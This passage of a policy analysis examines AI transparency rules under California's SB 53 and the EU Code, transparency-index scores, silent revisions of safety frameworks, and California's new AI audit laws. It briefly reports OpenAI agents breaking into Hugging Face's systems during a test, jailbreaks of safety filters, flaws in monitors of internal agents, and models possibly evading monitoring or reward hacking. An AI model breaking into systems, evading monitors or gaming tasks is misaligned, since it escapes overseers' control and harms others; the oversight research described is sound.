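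Financial reporting is a closer comparison. US companies write their own annual reports but must follow accounting principles that determine how they calculate their figures. After scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board to set standards for the auditors. AI lawmakers adopted the company-written report more readily than equivalents of the common accounting rules or the auditors. The Model Report goes somewhat further because it must include available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. The company can also arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services but have no part in writing the transparency report.

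Developers also kept most of their freedom to choose tests. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to justify its metrics but doesn't name any. A large developer in California follows a framework it wrote itself. The Code sets a higher standard. Its signatories' tests should be reproducible, and the results should be valid outside the test environment. Signatories decide which tests meet that standard, though the AI Office can object.

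A company's preferences can still shape what its document emphasises. *AI System Disclosures*, from the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that when a document emphasises architecture over training data, readers may wonder whether this reflects the system or an executive's decision. Many people who commented to the agency wanted more standardisation, and some wanted regulators to adopt the documentation formats. Regulators have since adopted the formats but have not standardised the tests. Specifying a test would only partly solve the problem, because models can rank differently on the multiple-choice test MMLU depending on the software implementation.

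The laws also kept documentation tied mainly to a model's release. This suits a smile detector that stays the same until the next version, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because customers find new uses for it and its developer may give it new tools. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed periodic reports for this reason. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a large developer can learn much about how people misuse an unchanged model without having to revise its report.

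The EU documents depart further from this habit. Annex IV requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale. A company must update its Model Report if a serious incident undermines its case for release. It may cover several closely related models in one report. Under the same chapter of the Code, it must send the AI Office an initial incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within ten days for a death. These incident reports are not public either.

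## What developers have published and who checks it

Major developers disclosed less about their models in late 2025 than in 2024, according to an index published by universities. SB 53 took effect a few weeks after the index came out. By September 2026, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California, Illinois and the White House turned to outside auditors in 2026.

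### Three editions of the Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have scored major developers since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company earns one point for each of 100 subjects, called indicators, on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build its flagship model, the model itself, and the model's distribution and effects. An unflattering disclosure earns the same point as a flattering one, so the score measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its model is.

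| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public sources for six |

These averages are hard to compare. In 2024, companies could include unpublished facts in their reports, and on average they added new information on 16.6 indicators. Some of those points were easy to get, for example when companies clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. For 2025, the researchers changed the indicators for the first time. They added questions on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and required more useful answers to some of the old questions. As a result, a company that published the same documents in both years could have scored lower in 2025.

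Part of the decline was real, however. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 operations), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the three most open companies. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Mistral AI's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

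IBM scored 95, the highest result so far, and disclosed six items that no other company did. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from being near the top. If so, a legal minimum will raise the lowest scores and leave the large companies' scores roughly the same.

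Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic model information, including size and architecture. Four of these six have signed all of the EU's Code of Practice, so they must record this information on the confidential Model Documentation Form.

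Test results were much easier to find, though outsiders could rarely repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. OpenAI had disclosed at least some of this information for GPT-4 in 2023.

### A second scorecard

*AI Transparency Atlas*, also from 2025, rated xAI very differently. Its researchers built an automated system that searches for a model's public documents and passes them to three language models. Each one classifies a topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or missing, and the majority classification is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. *AI Transparency Atlas* scored xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at about 80%, and smaller providers at between 40% and 65%.

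The choice of topics explains much of the gap between xAI's 80% and its 14 points in the index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and dangerous abilities and only 5% to hardware, software and energy, while about a third of the index's indicators concern the resources used to build a model. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and dual-use risks, topics that carry heavy weight in the Atlas. The two projects also set different standards. A detailed passage about a test can earn credit in the Atlas even if nobody outside the company could reproduce the result.

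The Atlas found the largest gaps in three safety topics, each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. SB 53 will do little about the gaps on hallucinations and child safety, because its risk summaries cover only catastrophic risk.

The leading developers' documents from 2025 show that the name "system card" implies little about what a document contains. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety tests of the five that the researchers compared, including red teaming by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 adds studies of the model's inner workings and of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Meta's for Llama 4 emphasises the model's environmental footprint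 and fine-tuning, among other things, and SB 53 requires neither. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing material on most of the subjects that large developers must now summarise (risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators), so the law mainly prevents them from stopping.

Smaller developers' cards are even harder to compare. The Atlas researchers counted 947 different section names in 100 cards on Hugging Face, including 97 for sections on how to use a model. They recommend that developers also publish documentation as structured data files, which is similar to what Illinois will require for risk summaries.

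### An accusation against OpenAI under SB 53

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra series of models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but the Midas Project found that OpenAI had not published them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

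A missing assessment could mean that OpenAI omitted a required summary or broke its own framework. Whether it did either depends on the exact wording of its promise and on how much its system cards already contained, since SB 53 accepts a very short summary. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI over this, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

The accusation shows one advantage of a public duty. OpenAI had made its promise in public, so an outsider could look for the assessments and report that they were missing. Nobody outside the AI Office could check a confidential Model Report this way.

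In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records that it would never put in a transparency report. But subpoenas normally follow a suspicion, so they do not replace routine checks.

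### Promises that change without notice

Holding a company to its safety framework is difficult if the framework keeps changing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each material change, it assessed whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, they would not. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to name the commitment, without saying what happened to it.

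Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but the justification may not help much. Suppose the large company that owns Heron 2, the imaginary frontier model, promises in its framework to test "every new model" for help with biological weapons. A later version promises this only for "significantly more capable" models, and the company explains that it has updated its framework to reflect international practice. The company has given a reason, but a reader would have to compare the two versions line by line to find the weakened promise. Zhu proposes that companies also list each change.

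Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its own four revisions. Anthropic's record is uneven, however. It also lists the changes to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but it has withdrawn the first three texts, so nobody can check the list against them.

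Zhu's percentages are less certain than the pattern they show. He used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and reviewed about a third of the results himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. Most of his corrections moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which affected the generous figure but barely changed the strict one.

### Models at work inside the company

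OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, whereas a transparency report is due when a company releases a model. SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes that term as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in did not meet the definition.

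Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The definition makes some sense for tests, because companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in them, and a duty to report every alarming result would overwhelm the state with reports and might discourage testing. That reasoning no longer applies once the model has reached somebody else's computers. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

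California's confidential summaries and the EU's Model Report both cover internal use, but neither rule specifies what the company should say. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest questions that would fill the gap:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on tests of AI research and programming; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones |
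| Use | The tasks the models do; whether they work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training code that an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what the company does when a model behaves worryingly |

Their definition of an internal model is wider than most. It includes models that customers can also use, if the company gives those models privileged work such as writing training code or evaluating other models. This is sensible, because the risk comes largely from what the model can access. Heron 2 may be harmless as a public chatbot but much riskier when it can edit the code that trains its successor. If it makes 1,000 changes to that code each week and experts review 95% of them, 50 unreviewed changes go in every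 week. The company would not have to disclose any of this in Heron 2's transparency report.

Developers have reasons to keep some of these facts private. The share of computing power used for internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and a sudden increase might push rivals to speed up. A description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a badly behaved model, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that this cannot protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator dislikes what it reads, but that is a weak reason for secrecy.

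The extra work should be modest. Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model before release and reported an average fourfold increase in productivity. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the test scores at every major internal upgrade or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Large developers already send summaries to California about that often.

### What "outside testing" can mean

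SB 53 does not require a large developer to describe the terms on which outsiders tested its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. A reader may therefore not know whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

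The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictive such terms can be. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A company could truthfully say that independent experts had investigated such an incident without mentioning these restrictions.

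Outsiders can find many flaws when they get better access. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around them, including jailbreaks that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. No one could have found these flaws by reading a system card. Charnock and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that openness improves safety.

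### The case for audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone will never justify trust in the most capable models, because some important facts are rightly confidential and others mean little to non-experts. An auditor could see the confidential material, check the company's claims against it and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including internal use of models, protection against theft, and how managers decide whether a model is safe enough. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer's report covers one model at a time.

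How much an audit can prove depends on its depth, and the paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Audits available today can therefore catch carelessness, exaggeration and inconsistent records, but they might miss deliberate deception.

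An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, its filters or its tools, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and these could easily describe a model that the company has since replaced.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or might one day audit them, such as METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the subject well, and they would also benefit if audits became compulsory.

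### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits but do not require them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes him saying that recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards.

Under SB 813, a state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation", a title for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the system as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

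The text of the second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets out what an auditor's report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results and the evidence for them
- possible remedies for each problem, where appropriate
- whether the company has followed its own safety rules
- anything the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law

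The fifth item would have revealed the limits on the OpenAI investigation. It closely resembles the information about outside testers that legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025, but here the auditor has to give it only to the company.

SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. In an early version, a company whose model injured someone could have used the model's certification as a defence. A later version would have made courts presume that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. This protects victims from a superficial certificate but gives companies less reason to pay for an audit. In August, legislators also removed a planned state commission and the instruction to write minimum safety standards.

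Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a trade association it belongs to opposed them. In its letter against SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that California was choosing auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should examine. It also complained that the bill did not require auditors to have a minimum level of experience or prove that their methods worked. A state title could then make a weak auditor look credible to customers and courts. The alliance added that companies might feel forced to buy a voluntary audit once courts could consider it.

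The complaint about qualifications is fair, although the agency can still set strict criteria. The alliance's preferred alternative, risk management programmes and impact assessments, is less convincing because companies carry these out themselves. A regulator would still have no independent check on whether a company's account was true.

### How much access an auditor needs

Developers often resist audits because access to a model can expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access matters by training a small program, called a probe, to audit models whose correct results they already knew. They varied the probe's access to the models' internal calculations, the number of queries it could send and its size.

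| Audit question | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small models | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input as the real one? | 1,500 small models | Seeing the internal calculations |
| Is the reply a lie? | Four large language models | Seeing one layer of internal calculations; further layers added little |

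For the first kind of audit, the importance of data is easy to see with Siskin, the imaginary hiring tool. Suppose that it recommends about 20% of applicants for interview and an auditor compares its results for men and women. With *n* applications from each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ *n*)

The margin of error is 11 percentage points with 100 applications from each group, so the auditor could miss serious discrimination, but it falls to about one point with 10,000 from each. The auditor needs a large collection of realistic CVs and permission to run them through the model, but not the model's weights, so Siskin's maker could not reasonably refuse by citing trade secrets.

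The second kind matters more for checking what companies report about themselves. A dishonest developer could give the auditor doctored answers, and in the experiment the probe could detect this reliably only with access to the model's internals. The models in the first two tests were tiny compared with a frontier model, so the results do not show how much access a real audit would need. They do suggest that a company can sometimes give an auditor less access if it allows more queries. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had little room for such a trade, because they could not send the main model any queries.

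### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

Both California laws allow the company being audited to pay the auditor. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that the industry urgently explore other ways to pay them. They also want auditors to be supervised by a public body modelled on the board that oversees accountants in the United States.

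People can also move between companies and their auditors. AB 1405 bars anyone who held a relevant job at a company from auditing that work for 12 months afterwards. The final law bars auditors from taking a job with the company only during the audit, while an earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit ended.

Few people have the necessary expertise, so moves between policy work, government and AI companies are hard to avoid. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, lists several in its notes on contributors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 California Report, has joined Anthropic, another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but they do show how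 quickly an auditor could become a colleague of the people under audit.

AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor broke the rules, but this provision does not mention reports that the AI company broke them. SB 53's protections exclude contractors, so an auditor's employee who discovers that a system card is false may have no protection under either law.

People also disagree about who should see the results. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company and keep a copy for ten years, but nobody has to publish it. An independent verification organisation must send the state and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, but the report need not include its findings on any company. The public could therefore learn how an auditor works without learning whether Heron 2's maker passed.

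The best reason for keeping full audit reports private is that they may describe weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. Companies might also show auditors less if they expected every document to become public. But if an audit is secret, the public has only the company's word that it went well, which is the problem audits are supposed to solve. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. AB 1405 would make this fairly easy, because auditors already have to write down the scope, the results and the gaps in their access, and those parts would seldom help an attacker.

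### The order of the deadlines

*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors (2026), advises California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The paper treats SB 53 as a first step whose value lies in producing evidence for later laws. How useful that evidence is will depend on the state's early decisions, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first. It also advises California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would make internal use far more important than the release that triggers a transparency report.

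The audit deadlines do not fit this advice very well, because companies will need auditors before anyone has settled how to judge them. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary White House accord signed in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. In Illinois, annual audits become compulsory for large developers in 2028. California must publish its criteria for expert auditors by 1 January 2028, but its register may not open until 2029.
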